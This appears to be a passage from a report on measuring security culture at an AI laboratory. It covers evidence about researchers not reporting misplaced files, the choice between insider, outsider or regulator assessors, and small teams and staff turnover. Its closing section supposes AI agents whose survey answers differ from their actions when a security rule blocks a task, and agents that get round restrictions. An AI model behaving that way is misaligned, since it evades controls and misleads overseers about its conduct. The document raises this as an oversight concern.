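| Survey | 120 researchers reply, and average 5.4 out of 7 on whether they could report their own mistake without harming their career | Researchers feel safe reporting (green) | The 60 who didn't reply may be the most wary |
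| Interviews | 7 of 12 researchers mention blame | Researchers fear blame (red) | All seven describe the same colleague, who lost a project after reporting a mistake |
| Records | Monitoring software found 30 misplaced files in a year, of which researchers had already reported 3 | Researchers seldom report mistakes (red) | Only one kind of mistake |
| Policy | The company promises not to retaliate | Managers want people to report (green) | Staff may not know about the promise or believe it |

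Averaging two green and two red ratings would give yellow and count the policy as much as the records. Comparing the conclusions is more informative. The survey covered whether reporting is safe, while the records cover whether researchers report. These findings don't contradict each other, because people can feel safe reporting and still not do it.

Assessors can also ask how surprising each finding would be if researchers reported most of their mistakes. The policy would be unsurprising, but it is weak evidence because most companies would have one whether or not their staff reported mistakes. The survey result is slightly more likely in a laboratory with good reporting. The records would be far more surprising. If researchers independently reported half of their misplaced files, the chance that they would have reported three or fewer of the 30 is about 4 in a million.

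The assessors can still conclude that researchers seldom report misplaced files, and they should rate this red, but they can't yet explain it. Fear of blame is consistent with the interviews, but the seven accounts describe the same case, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to seven. Alternatively, researchers may move the file back to the right place and consider the matter closed.

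The assessors should start by finding out what happened to the colleague. If project records show that he had asked to move before he reported the mistake, the seven interviewees have the story wrong. The story could still discourage people from reporting, so the company would need to correct it, with his permission.

Assessors could also count how often researchers reported faults in the laboratory's software. If researchers reported 40 faults in the same year, they evidently know how to report a problem and are willing to do so. However, this wouldn't distinguish between the two remaining explanations, because researchers can put a file back themselves but need someone else to repair the software.

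A short scenario could help show whether researchers stay silent out of fear or embarrassment, or because they think a problem they have fixed needs no report. Each researcher randomly receives one of two versions. In one, the researcher mistakenly saved a file in the wrong place; in the other, a software fault misplaced it. In both, the researcher has since moved the file back, so the versions differ only in who or what caused the problem. Suppose 60 researchers answer each version, and 80% would report the software's error but only 50% their own. The difference of 30 points has a margin of error of about 16, so it is unlikely to be chance, and fear or embarrassment explains at least part of the silence. If about 50% would report in both cases, the researchers probably think that a fixed problem needs no report. The laboratory would then have to explain why it does, for example because someone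 may have copied the file before it was moved back.

### Insiders, outsiders or a regulator

| Assessor | Access | Independence | Candour of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | Best: they know the work and may already have permission to see it | Weak: they assess their own managers | Mixed: people may trust a colleague or fear gossip |
| Hired outsiders | Whatever the company allows | Moderate: the company pays them and decides whether to hire them again | Probably best, if they keep the interview notes to themselves |
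| Regulator | Potentially wide, if the law allows it | Strongest | Probably worst: an admission could lead to a penalty |

The IAEA expects most nuclear organisations to prefer self-assessment because of confidentiality, though it recommends a balance between internal and external assessment. Insiders also have a reason to make the action plan work, because the result affects them. Perry (2016), in *Can a company really measure its own Safety Culture?*, describes how DNV GL (formerly DNV), which also assesses other organisations, rated its own safety culture using a survey, accident data, interviews and a review of its management system. The company first described what a world-class culture would look like. This was a sensible precaution, because a company that has already seen its results can easily set a standard to fit them.

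The Norwegian study combined all three roles in the table. In 2009 the rail regulator gave the administration a three-year safety authorisation on condition that it improved its safety management, including its culture. The administration hired DNV, and its general director took a close interest in the work. DNV did the interviews and presented its conclusions to the regulator, the transport ministry and accident investigators. Employees could therefore talk about unreported mistakes without admitting them directly to the regulator.

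AI companies could copy much of this arrangement without a regulator. A board committee, a major customer or an insurer could insist on an assessment. Insiders would gather the records, which they can already access, and an outsider would interview the staff and keep the notes. The outsider's contract should cover at least two assessments, so the company can't punish an unwelcome first report by hiring somebody else. WINS's advice to keep the security department from running the survey applies to the whole assessment.

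### Small teams, new staff and AI agents

Combining methods increases the risk of identifying individuals. An anonymous survey comment from a team of four, an interview about the same incident and an access log with names could together point to one researcher, even if none of them would on its own. Assessors can also reduce this risk by discussing only what each method suggests about the group when they meet, so the people who analyse the logs never need to see the survey comments.

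Fast growth makes a baseline less useful. Suppose the laboratory grows from 200 people to 300 in a year, while 40 of the original staff leave. Only 160 of the 300 were there for the first survey. If they still average 5.4 and the 140 newcomers average 4.6, the overall average falls to about 5.0, although none of the original staff has changed their mind. The form should therefore ask whether people joined before or after the last survey. Those who left may have been the least happy, so even the average for long-serving staff can rise without anyone's view improving.

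DNV didn't expect the rail administration's culture to change between its two assessments, which were about a year and a half apart, but half of an AI company's workforce could turn over in that time. Newcomers' behaviour can also be useful evidence. If people who joined six months ago already hide their mistakes as longer-serving colleagues do, the habit is probably part of the laboratory's culture and not limited to a few individuals.

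The finished report is itself worth stealing, because a spy who reads that researchers seldom report misplaced files learns where to look and that a missing file will probably go unreported. The IAEA allows for two versions, a complete one for internal use and a public one without sensitive information. An AI company could publish its methods, the response rate for each group, the number of red, yellow and green results, and how many of last year's red problems it has fixed. It should not publish which systems are weak. Since a company could also leave out embarrassing results, an outsider who has read both versions should publicly confirm that the public version is fair.

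AI agents now do some of the work, and a staff survey does not cover them. An agent's answers to the questionnaire would reflect how its developers trained it to answer, which may have little to do with what it does when a security rule blocks its task. Its actions are better evidence, and a company can log them more completely than a person's.

An assessment that covers only people could show an improvement while security gets worse. Suppose researchers misplaced 30 files last year and 10 this year, because agents now do much of the filing, and the agents misplaced 40 this year. The researchers' figure has fallen by two-thirds, but the total has risen from 30 to 50. Assessors should count both and find out who is responsible for reporting an agent's mistake. If the researcher who gave the agent its task and the infrastructure team each expect the other to report it, nobody will. Assessors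 can still survey the people who supervise the agents, and should ask them what they did the last time an agent got round a restriction.
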